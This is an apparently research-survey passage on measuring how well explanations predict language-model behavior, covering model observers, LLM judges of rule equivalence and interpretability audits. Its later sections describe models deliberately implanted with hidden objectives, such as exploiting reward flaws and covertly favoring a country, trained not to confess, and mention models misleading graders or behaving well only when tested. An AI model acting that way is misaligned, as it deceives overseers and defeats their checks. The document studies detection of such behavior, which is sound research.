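However, an explanation can help the observer just by revealing the hidden class names. To measure this effect, Poché and colleagues created a deliberately useless explanation that gives each class's name as its concept. An observer told that "Class 0" goes with "surgeon" can go back to classifying the biographies itself, without learning anything about how the classifier chooses between labels. This explanation reveals the meaning of every label, so it differs from the ones that leakage-adjusted simulatability deals with, which give away the answer to a single question.

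When the prompt showed the real class names, the useless explanation raised Qwen's average score by only 0.002 over no explanation. With anonymous names, it raised the score by 0.138, more than any real method did. The best real method raised it by about 0.116. Some of that gain may have come from information about the classifier, but we can't tell from the experiment how much, because words like "D.D.S." and "teeth" also reveal that a class is "dentist". They would still reveal it if the class names were removed from the explanations.

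The result also shows that Qwen could use explanations when it needed them. Its small gains with real class names are therefore less likely to have come from an inability to understand the explanations.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline like this one whenever the class names are anonymous. They also recommend using several observers, preferably more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Investigators should repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that an observer can't easily solve them from what it learned in training.

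Their other recommendation is to oversample the target model's errors. Hase and Bansal had done this in their tests with students, so that nobody could score well just by giving the correct answers. But if the sample contained only errors and each question had two possible answers, an observer could get a perfect score by always giving the wrong one.

### How closely model observers match people

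Chen and colleagues treat people as the "gold" observers, because people are the intended readers of explanations. They checked model observers by how well their inferences from an explanation matched those of human annotators, who had first passed a qualifying test. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

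If two people agree on 75 percent of questions and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.5.

| Pair of observers | StrategyQA questions | Choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so Chen and colleagues used it in place of people to choose replies. But people agreed poorly on that task. Their kappa was 0.265, which would mean agreeing on only 63 percent of the questions if there were two equally common answers. GPT-4 could therefore match the agreement between people and still be unreliable.

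Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's higher figure on the replies means its judgments were less noisy than people's. For a rough estimate of how much noise could remain, suppose each question has one correct inference, the two possible answers are equally common, and annotators make independent random mistakes. The kappa between two annotators is then the square of the kappa between one annotator and the correct inferences. An observer that always made the correct inference would have a kappa with a typical person of √0.504, or 0.71, on StrategyQA and √0.265, or 0.51, on the replies. GPT-4's kappas were well below both. On these assumptions, it was slightly worse than an average annotator on StrategyQA and slightly better on the replies.

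The assumptions probably favor the idea of a gold observer too much. Annotators could also answer that they couldn't tell, and some disagreed about what an explanation implies, as in the turtles and sharks example. More annotators would average out random mistakes but wouldn't settle that kind of disagreement. The score would still depend on which people the investigator recruited and how the instructions defined an implication.

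Even a model observer that agrees well with people may benefit from explanations by a different amount. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations helped model observers far more than they helped people. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank its explanation methods in the same order as model observers do. A gain for a model observer is evidence that an explanation contains usable information, but only a test with people can show whether people can use it.

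### Training explanations to raise the score

Model observers are cheap and fast, so a developer can also use their predictions as a training signal, as Chen and colleagues suggested. An observer's weaknesses then matter more, because the target model may learn to exploit them.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write step-by-step reasoning that helps an observer predict their answers. In one setting, the original question contains a planted hint about the answer, and the probe input is the same question without the hint. The observer reads the model's reasoning and predicts its answer to the probe. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to say whether the hint mattered, trying up to ten times until the observer predicts correctly. Training then makes the model more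 likely to produce the successful reasoning and less likely to produce the unsuccessful reasoning. The model may continue to follow hints as long as it says so in its reasoning.

The main measure in this setting is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the observer detects that a hint changed the answer, and how often it correctly concludes that a hint did not. An observer therefore can't score well by always blaming the hint. Training raised the measure by 31 to 48 points on four datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, the observer detected 87 percent of the hints that had changed an answer, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The improvement carried over to new hints and new datasets.

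In the second setting, a language model wrote related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts looked for questions that the target model and the observer answered differently, so that the observer couldn't predict the target's answers just by giving its own. Training raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, accuracy fell slightly, whereas training with hints had raised the other measure by 35 points. The two measures aren't directly comparable.

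A hint planted in the original question indicates what the model's explanation should mention. Hase and Potts also tried putting the hint in the probe input instead. The trained model then had to guess which hint to discuss, and discussing the wrong one didn't help the observer. Training helped little with related questions, perhaps because they can change almost anything about the original. It also largely failed with hints that an answer was wrong. For Qwen3-235B, the measure rose from 53 to 57 percent with those hints, compared with 34 to 72 percent with hints that favored an answer.

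Some of the gains on related questions did not come from the reasoning. Hase and Potts could separate these gains from the rest because they also had the observer predict from the target model's original answer alone. On two of the four datasets, these predictions improved too, which accounted for the gain. Training had made the target model's answers more consistent, and so easier to predict, without making its reasoning more informative. On the other two datasets, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

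Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on reports about odd behaviors, which listed the likely causes, the experiments supporting each one, and the causes that experiments had ruled out. They did not use an observer's predictions as the reward. The models' explanations helped weak observers and misled strong ones, compared with each observer's accuracy when it saw only the original conversation. The five observers ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

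A separate test showed that training can make a model's explanations sound more candid without making them more accurate. Users described a dispute and gave their opinion of who was at fault. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 percent of those where it made little or no difference. Before training, both figures were 1 percent.

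The same explanations can raise one observer's accuracy and lower another's. Suppose they imply the right prediction 65 percent of the time, and observers always follow them. An observer that was right 55 percent of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while one that was right 80 percent of the time loses 15. A developer who tested the explanations only with the weaker observer would think the training had worked. A weak observer can also make explanations look worse than they are because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, it may fail to apply one that is mostly correct.

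### What the usual precautions fix

Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy their observers reach without an explanation, which is a good answer to the objection that the observers could have predicted the answers anyway. Three of the five observers (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 3 Flash) were also target models, and each could often have predicted its own answers by answering the questions. But it could do this just as well without an explanation, so this ability can't explain a gain from adding one.

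However, subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for an observer that ignores the explanation. The gain is then zero whether the explanation is useless or excellent, so a positive gain is better evidence than a gain of zero. To interpret a zero, the investigator needs to show that the same observer improves when given an explanation known to be good, as Mills and colleagues did with GPT-4 and a simple formula.

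Other precautions also remove one fault and leave another.

| Precaution | Fault it removes | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting accuracy without the explanation | Credit for predictions the observer could make anyway | Observers that ignore good explanations |
| Oversampling the target model's errors | High scores from always giving the correct answer | Errors that the observer and target model share |
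| Choosing probes that the observer and target model answer differently | Credit for shared errors | Probes selected to suit one observer |
| Hiding the class names | Choosing a label by its name | Explanations that reveal the names |
| Using several observers | Dependence on one model's quirks | Habits that the observers have in common |
| Asking questions with no correct answer | Predicting from knowledge of the correct answer | Opinions that the observer and target model share |

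Using several observers is less of a safeguard if they tend to make the same predictions. The three observers in *ConSim* all ranked the same explanation method first, but they may all have relied on the same shortcut. In the 2026 study by Poché and colleagues, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same predictions about 85 percent of the time, so their similar results aren't three independent confirmations. Averaging across observers can also hide opposite effects. The gain of 10 points and the loss of 15 in the earlier example would average to a loss of 2.5, which describes neither observer. The main result of Mayne and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because all five of their observers gained on average and their conclusions held when they changed the pool.

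On harder tasks, the observer's own knowledge is less useful, but an explanation can improve the observer's predictions just by teaching it to solve the problem. ALMANACS was designed to rule out this kind of help, like the calculus lesson. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the effect, but substituting another model's explanation of the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues did, helps to measure it.

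## How reliable judges of rule equivalence are

An equivalence judge, which compares a stated rule with the correct one, avoids the observer's problems because it doesn't predict anything. The score then depends on how often the judge is right. Only a few studies have checked judges' accuracy directly, and they use different criteria for when two rules are the same.

### Three standards of sameness

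Two rules can be equivalent in three ways. They can have the same meaning, so that anyone who understands both sentences can see that they agree. They can give the same output on every possible input, even if no reader would notice. Or they can give the same output on the inputs that matter, such as the requests a model will receive. Rules with the same meaning give the same outputs on every input, but the reverse isn't always true.

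| One rule | Another rule | Same meaning | Same outputs on every input | Same outputs on the inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't contain "slow" | The word "slow" is absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The number is divisible by 9 | The number's digits add up to a multiple of 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contains "dog" in lower case | Contains "dog" in upper or lower case | No | No | Yes, if every input is in lower case |
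| Contains "throw" at least three times | Contains "throw" at least twice | No | No | No, if some inputs contain it exactly twice |

Someone who has forgotten the arithmetic would judge the two rules about the number 9 not equivalent, even though they make identical predictions. No procedure can decide for every pair of computer programs whether they always give the same output, so a judge that only reads two complicated rules will sometimes have to guess.

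Most uses of a stated rule only require the outputs to agree on the inputs that matter. The investigator has to decide which inputs matter before seeing any verdicts. An input that triggers harmful behavior should count even if it is rare.

Ordinary English makes all three standards harder to apply. Sherburn and colleagues accepted "has a number in it" as a match for a rule about containing a digit, although a string with the word "seven" arguably has a number but no digit. They also had GPT-4 reword the rule "contains 'capybara' or 'pineapple'", and one version was that the input has either word. Some readers would take this to exclude inputs with both, and the benchmark has a separate rule for that case. Similar wording can also hide a real difference. In one worked example, they describe a rule about the third word as a rule about "position 2", evidently counting from zero. A judge not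 told this would match it with a rule about the second word.

### Judges checked against people

To test how well GPT-4 judges whether rules match, Sherburn and colleagues collected 110 rules written by their trained GPT-3, and a person decided whether each one matched the intended rule. They set aside 32 of the rules to supply examples for GPT-4's prompt and tested GPT-4 on the other 78. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the person on about 95 percent of these. If that was 74 of the 78, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 87 to 98 percent.

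When few pairs match, a judge can be highly accurate without being able to recognize equivalent rules. Sherburn and colleagues don't report how many of the 78 pairs matched, but GPT-3 averaged only 6 percent on the benchmark after training on correct statements of other rules. If only 6 percent of the 78 pairs matched, a judge that always answered "different" would have been about 94 percent accurate.

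GPT-4 probably accepted far fewer than 5 percent of incorrect rules, without rejecting many correct ones. At a 5 percent error rate, it should have accepted about ten of the 200 rules that GPT-3 wrote before any training on correct statements. It accepted none, which suggests that its error rate on incorrect rules was below about 1.5 percent. GPT-4 could also have accepted none because it rejected some correct rules, but Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of answers by hand, which makes many such mistakes unlikely.

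*Legal Rule Induction* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a judge on longer and less tidy rules. The researchers gave language models sets of five to ten Chinese court cases and asked for the legal rules the courts had followed. One such rule is that defendants who compensate their victims and obtain forgiveness may get a lighter sentence. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then decided whether each stated rule was logically equivalent to any rule listed by trained annotators. The researchers reviewed its verdicts on 114 rules, three from each of 38 combinations of model and method, and considered about 97 percent of the verdicts correct. With 111 correct out of 114, the confidence interval is about 93 to 99 percent.

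This result looks stronger than the one for GPT-4, but the review was less strict. The reviewers knew the judge's conclusion when they said whether it was correct, so they may have approved borderline verdicts that they would not have reached themselves. In the ArticulateRules check, by contrast, the person labeled the pairs before GPT-4 judged them.

Comparing a rule with a whole list also creates more chances for a false match. The lists had about five rules on average. If a judge wrongly matched 2 percent of pairs of rules that aren't equivalent, and its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one false match in a list of five such rules about 10 percent of the time.

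### Changing one part of an explanation

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show which differences it detects. To measure this, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, changed explanations one part at a time. The original explanations were AI-generated and covered unexpected findings in biology. Each was a causal chain from an initiating event, such as a drug blocking a receptor, through several steps to the finding. A language model made edited copies, and a program checked that each copy contained only the intended change. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether the original and the copy described the same mechanism.

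The judge never labeled a reworded mechanism as different, even when the edit also replaced biological terms with synonyms. It labeled 83 percent of pairs as different when the edit replaced the first step of the chain, but only 13 percent when the edit replaced a middle step.

These verdicts depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The main instructions defined a mechanism by its initiating event and its essential route to the finding. Without any definition, the judge called only 38 percent of the pairs with a new first step different. That share rose to 96 percent when the judge had to compare the first step, the route and the outcome separately before giving a verdict, and the share for pairs with a new middle step rose to 21 percent. The choice of judge model mattered much less. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other on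 96 to 98 percent of a set of unedited pairs.

The 38 percent may not be an error rate, because a judge given no definition of "mechanism" could reasonably have used a looser one. It's also unclear whether a changed middle step should always make two rules count as different. For example, a stated rule might be "when a user mentions a deadline, the model assumes that speed matters most and skips its checks". Replacing "a deadline" with "a manager" changes which prompts the rule covers, but replacing "speed matters most" with "the user has already checked the work" doesn't change when the rule predicts skipped checks. A judge that ignores the second change is right if the rule only has to predict behavior, but wrong if the rule has to name the cause.

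Byun and colleagues also tried two methods that need less computation. One measures how many distinctive words two texts share, and the other compares numerical representations of their meaning. Of the pairs with a new first step, the first method classified 0 percent as different and the second 8 percent, since most of the text hadn't changed. Such methods would probably also be poor at distinguishing "starts with 'lizard'" from "does not start with 'lizard'".

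Equivalence is symmetric, so a judge should give the same verdict whichever explanation comes first. Reversing the order changed 5.6 percent of the verdicts on the edited pairs. One verdict in each changed pair must be wrong, so at least 2.8 percent of the verdicts were errors. Repeating the comparison in the same order never changed a verdict, so a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still make mistakes. The study had no human labels, so the total error rate is unknown.

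### What other model judges get wrong

Most research on model judges is about choosing the better of two answers or grading a single answer. It is still relevant to judging equivalence, because a judge that rates one of two equally good answers as better is reporting a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

The simplest test is to show the judge the same text twice and check that it prefers neither copy. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* that judges almost always pass. Two judges never preferred one copy over the other in 408 trials on a standard benchmark, and two other judges did so only twice in another 408.

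But passing this test is weak evidence that a judge can recognize a rewording. Usami and colleagues also wrote pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Three older open models had all called identical texts equal, but on these pairs Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner in 26 percent of trials, Qwen2.5-14B in 99 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in every trial. Llama chose almost entirely by position, picking the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs. Some of the Qwen models' preferences may have been reasonable, because two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in quality.

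Computer programs make a cleaner test because researchers can run them to establish the right answer. Usami and colleagues built 96 sets of three short programs, each with a reference, an equivalent program written in different code, and a faulty one. They checked the programs on every input in a limited range, 51,960 in total. Three newer judges then compared pairs of programs and called the equivalent ones equal every time, in both orders. They didn't simply call every pair equal, since under neutral instructions gpt-oss-120b always preferred the correct program to the faulty one, and Qwen3.8 did so in 96 percent of trials.

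This is encouraging for rules as precise as a short program. However, the programs came from only eight simple templates, and a small change to the prompt could affect the verdicts. In a separate test on 32 sets, Usami and colleagues sometimes showed the judge a third program that it wasn't supposed to choose. With that program visible, Qwen3.8 called equivalent programs equal 86 percent of the time, down from 100 percent without it.

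The choice of judge matters more on less precise tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared ten judges on four datasets, though it did not use every judge in every experiment. No judge was best on all four datasets. Even MiniMax-M2.7, the best judge on one dataset, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts on another when the order of the two answers was reversed.

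Judges repeat their mistakes, which limits how much taking several votes helps. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times, the correlation between its errors was 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

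Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three leading models and three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's legal reasoning against that of the European Court of Human Rights. This is closer to judging equivalence than choosing a favorite would be, because the graders had a reference to compare with. The models were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students, even though the two groups gave similar grades on average. On a five-point scale for how thorough the reasoning was, the students' averages for three kinds of prompt were 3.95, 4.45 and 4.22, while the models' were 3.61, 4.13 and 4.00. A judge can rank methods in the same order as people do and still often be wrong about individual cases.

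A panel's behavior may at least help identify which of its verdicts need checking. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied panels of 5 to 17 judges whose majority verdicts were wrong 19 to 37 percent of the time across benchmarks. It estimates each verdict's risk of error from three signs: whether the panel was undecided, whether judges' confidence differed from what the rest of the panel implied, and whether changes in order or instructions affected the result. On a benchmark of exam questions, 23 percent of all verdicts were wrong, but only 6 percent of the half rated safest were. On a harder benchmark about following instructions, the error rate was 37 percent overall and still 24 percent for the safest half.

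### People as judges

These studies mostly treat human judgments as correct and do little to check them. In the ArticulateRules check, each pair had one human label, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels. Usami and colleagues left a set of reworded natural-language answers out of their benchmark results because nobody had independently confirmed that the answers in each pair were equivalent.

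Fan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Three law graduate students independently wrote down the rules in 20 sets of cases. For each pair of students, the researchers divided the number of rules that both had found by the number that at least one had found. This score was 0.87 to 0.90 for rules that came directly from statutes, but only 0.55 to 0.57 for unwritten rules that the students had to infer from the judges' decisions. If two students each listed ten unwritten rules, a score of 0.55 would mean they had about seven in common.

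This measures whether people find the same rules, which is harder than recognizing that two given rules are the same. But most stated rules about language models resemble the unwritten legal rules, because people have to infer both from decisions. So we should expect people to disagree about them more than about rules like "contains the word 'lizard'".

People can also fail to notice that two precise rules are equivalent. For example, one student gave Wason the same wrong rule twice in different words. That student wasn't comparing two sentences, so this is only weak evidence of how well people would judge equivalence. Having several people label each pair would at least show where they disagree.

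### How a few errors can distort a score

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of equivalent pairs that it marks as matches, and its *specificity* is the share of different pairs that it marks as different. Suppose both are 95 percent, and the judge marks 100 of 1,000 stated rules as correct. About 56 of the 1,000 are actually correct, and the judge accepts 53 of them. It also accepts 5 percent of the other 944, which is 47 rules. The true success rate is therefore about 5.6 percent, compared with the 10 percent the judge reports, and almost half of the rules it accepts are wrong.

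Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. They correct for it with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 ÷ 0.90. The table shows the formula's results for other scores from the same judge.

| Rules marked correct | Rules really correct | Share of marked rules that are wrong |
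|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 47% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 0.3% |

The same judge is therefore good enough for a model that usually states its rules correctly but very misleading for one that rarely does, as is true of many of the models in these studies.

Sherburn and colleagues considered an error rate of one in twenty acceptable because they mainly wanted to know whether a new method improved on an old one. The formula supports this if the judge has the same error rates for both methods. With 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, a true improvement of 20 points appears as 18. But suppose two models each state 20 percent of their rules correctly, and the judge accepts 2 percent of one model's wrong rules and 10 percent of the other's, perhaps because the other writes more fluently. With 95 percent sensitivity, the models would score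 about 21 and 27 percent.

To use the formula, the investigator also has to know the judge's error rates, and a small check can't establish them. When a judge marks 10 percent of rules correct, a specificity of 98 percent implies a true rate of 8.6 percent, while a specificity of 92 percent implies 2.3 percent. A specificity of 87 percent, the bottom of the interval for GPT-4's overall accuracy, gives an impossible negative rate. In that case, either the judge's specificity is higher than assumed or the sample of marked rules happened to contain few false matches.

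A judge's error rate on easy pairs of rules won't apply to hard pairs. Few judges would confuse the mismatched rules about "coast" and the letter "c" in GPT-4's instructions. GPT-3's mistakes were often much closer to the intended rule, such as "repeats" instead of "at least three times".

Errors may also be concentrated in one kind of rule. After training, GPT-3 got its highest score, 40 percent, on a rule that requires two words to appear in sorted order. If GPT-4 had tended to overlook the order requirement, it would have accepted answers that only named the two words, and its overall accuracy might still have been 95 percent. The correction applies to the average, so it can't be used to identify which verdicts are wrong.

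### Finding an input that separates the rules

An investigator can often replace the judge's opinion with a test by looking for an input on which the two rules give different outputs. For "contains a digit" and "has a number in it", one such input might be "oh seven green walk open", which contains a number word but no digit. A judge that calls two rules different should have to provide an input like this, which can be checked by hand or with code, because otherwise its verdict may rest only on the rules' wording.

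The investigator can also run a more useful test by giving the separating input to the target model. If the model answers "True" to the string with "seven" in it, the looser rule predicted its behavior better, regardless of which rule the model's developer intended.

Running both rules is better when they are precise and the investigator can generate suitable inputs. It applies the chosen standard directly, and if the range of inputs is limited, it may even allow a complete check, as with the short programs. But whoever translates the rules into code has to settle the same ambiguities as a judge would. A short random test can also miss rare differences. In strings of five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, a given word appears exactly twice in about one string in 100,000. An investigator would therefore need about 300,000 strings for a 95 percent chance of distinguishing "at least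 twice" from "at least three times". A judge that reads the two rules can see the difference immediately and suggest a string to test.

A judge is more useful when the rules are too vague to run, such as "it is more cautious with upset users" and "it hedges when people seem distressed". Judges also suit a first pass through thousands of statements, most of which are plainly wrong. In either case, the judge should be able to answer that the wording doesn't settle whether two rules are equivalent, because forcing a yes or no hides the ambiguity in the score.

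### What a judge should have to show

Before using a judge, the investigator should specify in its instructions which standard of equivalence applies and which inputs matter. At least two people should then apply the same definition to a sample of rule pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the investigator needs to revise the definition before measuring the judge's accuracy.

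The sample used to test a judge should come from the statements it will actually score, with extra near misses that change one condition, number, exception or outcome. The sample must also be large enough to measure each kind of error. If the judge's specificity is around 95 percent, measuring it to within about two points takes roughly 460 pairs that don't match. A judge that makes no false matches on 300 such pairs probably has a specificity of at least 99 percent on pairs of that kind. Measuring sensitivity requires a separate sample of matching pairs, including some with very different wording.

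The judge should give the same verdict when the rules switch places or when harmless extra words are added to one of them. The investigator should repeat these checks for each kind of rule and each model under comparison, since averages can hide serious weaknesses. When given strict instructions, one judge that Usami and colleagues tested chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 80 percent of trials overall but only 38 percent of trials about following precise instructions.

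The program that collects the verdicts needs checking too. Another judge in the same study, Devstral Small 2, broke the required format in 34 percent of its answers by adding extra formatting. A program that counted unreadable answers as "different" would have lowered the scores of the models whose rules Devstral was judging.

When correct rules are rare, the most useful safeguard is to have a person read every rule the judge accepts. In the example with 1,000 rules, this means reading 100. If the person makes no mistakes, this removes all 47 false matches, and the only remaining errors are the three or so correct rules the judge rejected.

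## Whether the scores can be relied on in safety evaluations

A person who reads every rule a judge accepts can catch the judge's mistakes only if somebody knows the correct rule. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually doesn't know it, and often can't check the answers to questions they may have, such as whether the model wrote a misleading comment to fool a grader or behaved well only because it suspected a test. Researchers can score explanations only on behavior they can check, so the scores matter for safety only if success there carries over to behavior they can't check.

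### Experiments on behavior that nobody implanted

To study behavior that had arisen naturally, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause. The target model first answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior, such as a coding mistake or a strange choice in a story. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single answer shows the behavior. This question stays the same from then on.

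Next, the investigator runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, the target model answers another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every answer. Finally, a judge model rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues keep only explanations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $2.

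This process produced the example of Gemma-3-27B and the random-number function, in which renaming the parameters "max" and "min" cut the errors from 26 in 30 answers to 1. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57 percent, so the problem was not limited to the original two words. The error rate was about 93 percent when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did lowered the rate only to about 73 percent.

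Because the investigator's written explanation may still be incomplete or wrong, Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits. They turn each investigation into up to four claims, each predicting that a particular edit will change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, and as false if it was 15 or less. They leave out edits with effects in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had considered each one worth testing.

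Three filters remove claims that would make poor test items. One removes claims with vague causes, such as several story elements that together make a certain character name more likely. Another removes claims whose effects disappear when a second agent makes the same edit in its own way, and the third removes claims based on edits that change more than one thing. The filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294. The main findings were the same without the filters.

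CHIVE is best suited to strong, frequent behaviors. The investigator pursued a behavior only if it appeared in at least 30 percent of the answers to a prompt, so it would not pursue code sabotage that appeared in one answer in twenty. A behavior with a rare trigger could qualify only if the trigger appeared among the 4,714 prompts used for testing.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into features with short labels. A predictor model read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It did this either with no tool or with up to five calls to one of the tools. The tools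 could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment.

The table shows how often, in percent, each predictor gave a true claim about Gemma a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
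| With activation oracle | 81.0 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 80.8 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 81.2 | 80.9 | 74.6 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, and attempts to improve the prompts and settings made no difference.

The tools did affect the predictions. The natural-language autoencoder reversed Opus's verdict on 16 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behavior and 10 percent of the others, mostly toward predicting no effect. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma supplied the channel "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded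 that changing the default would have no effect.

The natural-language autoencoder's outputs almost always described both the edited feature and the behavior, but a reader could usually see both in the conversation. The outputs explicitly stated the causal link between them for only three (0.6 percent) of 479 claims whose edit changed the behavior. When Karvonen and colleagues searched the descriptions from every position in the conversation, not just the ones the predictor had chosen, the figure was only 1.2 percent.

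Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unclear how much higher a better tool could have scored.

### Investigators looking for implanted behaviors

The same kinds of tool had looked more useful in auditing games, where investigators search for a behavior that was implanted in the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Three of four human teams, whose tools included sparse autoencoders, discovered the objective. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than the baseline agents.

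A single model can't show how widely such results apply, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviors included subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team made four versions of the model for each behavior, 56 in all. Half the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

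Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with up to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the guesses with a description of the implanted behavior and marked the run successful if any guess captured it. The grader's instructions ruled out vague guesses, but Sheshadri and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts against human judgments. As with the lists of legal rules, every extra guess is another chance for a false match. If the grader accepted 2 percent of incorrect guesses, with independent errors, it would pass about 18 percent of runs in which all ten guesses were wrong. Grading each list against the behavior of a different model would give an estimate of how often such false passes occur.

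Investigators that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Those with the best tool succeeded in 58.0 percent. The tool had another model write many fragments of text for the target model to continue, and it did not use activations.

Tools that read or changed activations clearly helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, and the tools raised average success on them from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behavior from conversations. On models that received the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

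### The same behavior, trained in different ways

AuditBench's training methods also affected how strongly the models showed their behaviors, which could explain some of these differences. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, to state false facts about baking cakes, favor Italian food or mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. They also checked the model that detected these behaviors against labeled answers and found 89 to 99 percent agreement.

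How easily the tools exposed a behavior still varied widely. Which training methods made behaviors harder to expose often depended on the behavior, the tool and the base model. The most consistent result was that behaviors were usually among the hardest to expose when the examples were mixed into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise.

Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on answers written by the original ones. Using an activation oracle's output, a model correctly identified the behavior 41.1 percent of the time for the original models, but only 16.3 percent for the new ones. A researcher could therefore make the same tool look good or bad by choosing how to implant the behavior. The models were small and their behaviors harmless, so these percentages may not apply to larger models with more serious faults.

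Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes behaviors easier to find because it leaves something out of place. For example, investigators have found a model's secret word by looking for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. This method would not explain Gemma's mistake about the random-number function, because the parameter names that caused it are in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which of the many things there mattered. Success at detecting out-of-place concepts is therefore weak evidence of success at identifying which part of a prompt caused a behavior.

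Auditing games also give credit only for finding the behavior that researchers meant to implant. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that an error in their training data had taught some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own answers. Before they corrected the data and retrained the models, an investigator that reported this fault would have been right about the model but earned no credit.

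### Checkable cases as a proxy

Anyone who can run the model can rename two parameters and see what happens, without an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test has no direct use, but they defend it as a proxy for cases in which developers want to explain an unusual behavior and can't check the explanation. Developers would have more reason to trust a tool in those cases if it improved predictions where they can check them, and they have less reason if it fails there.

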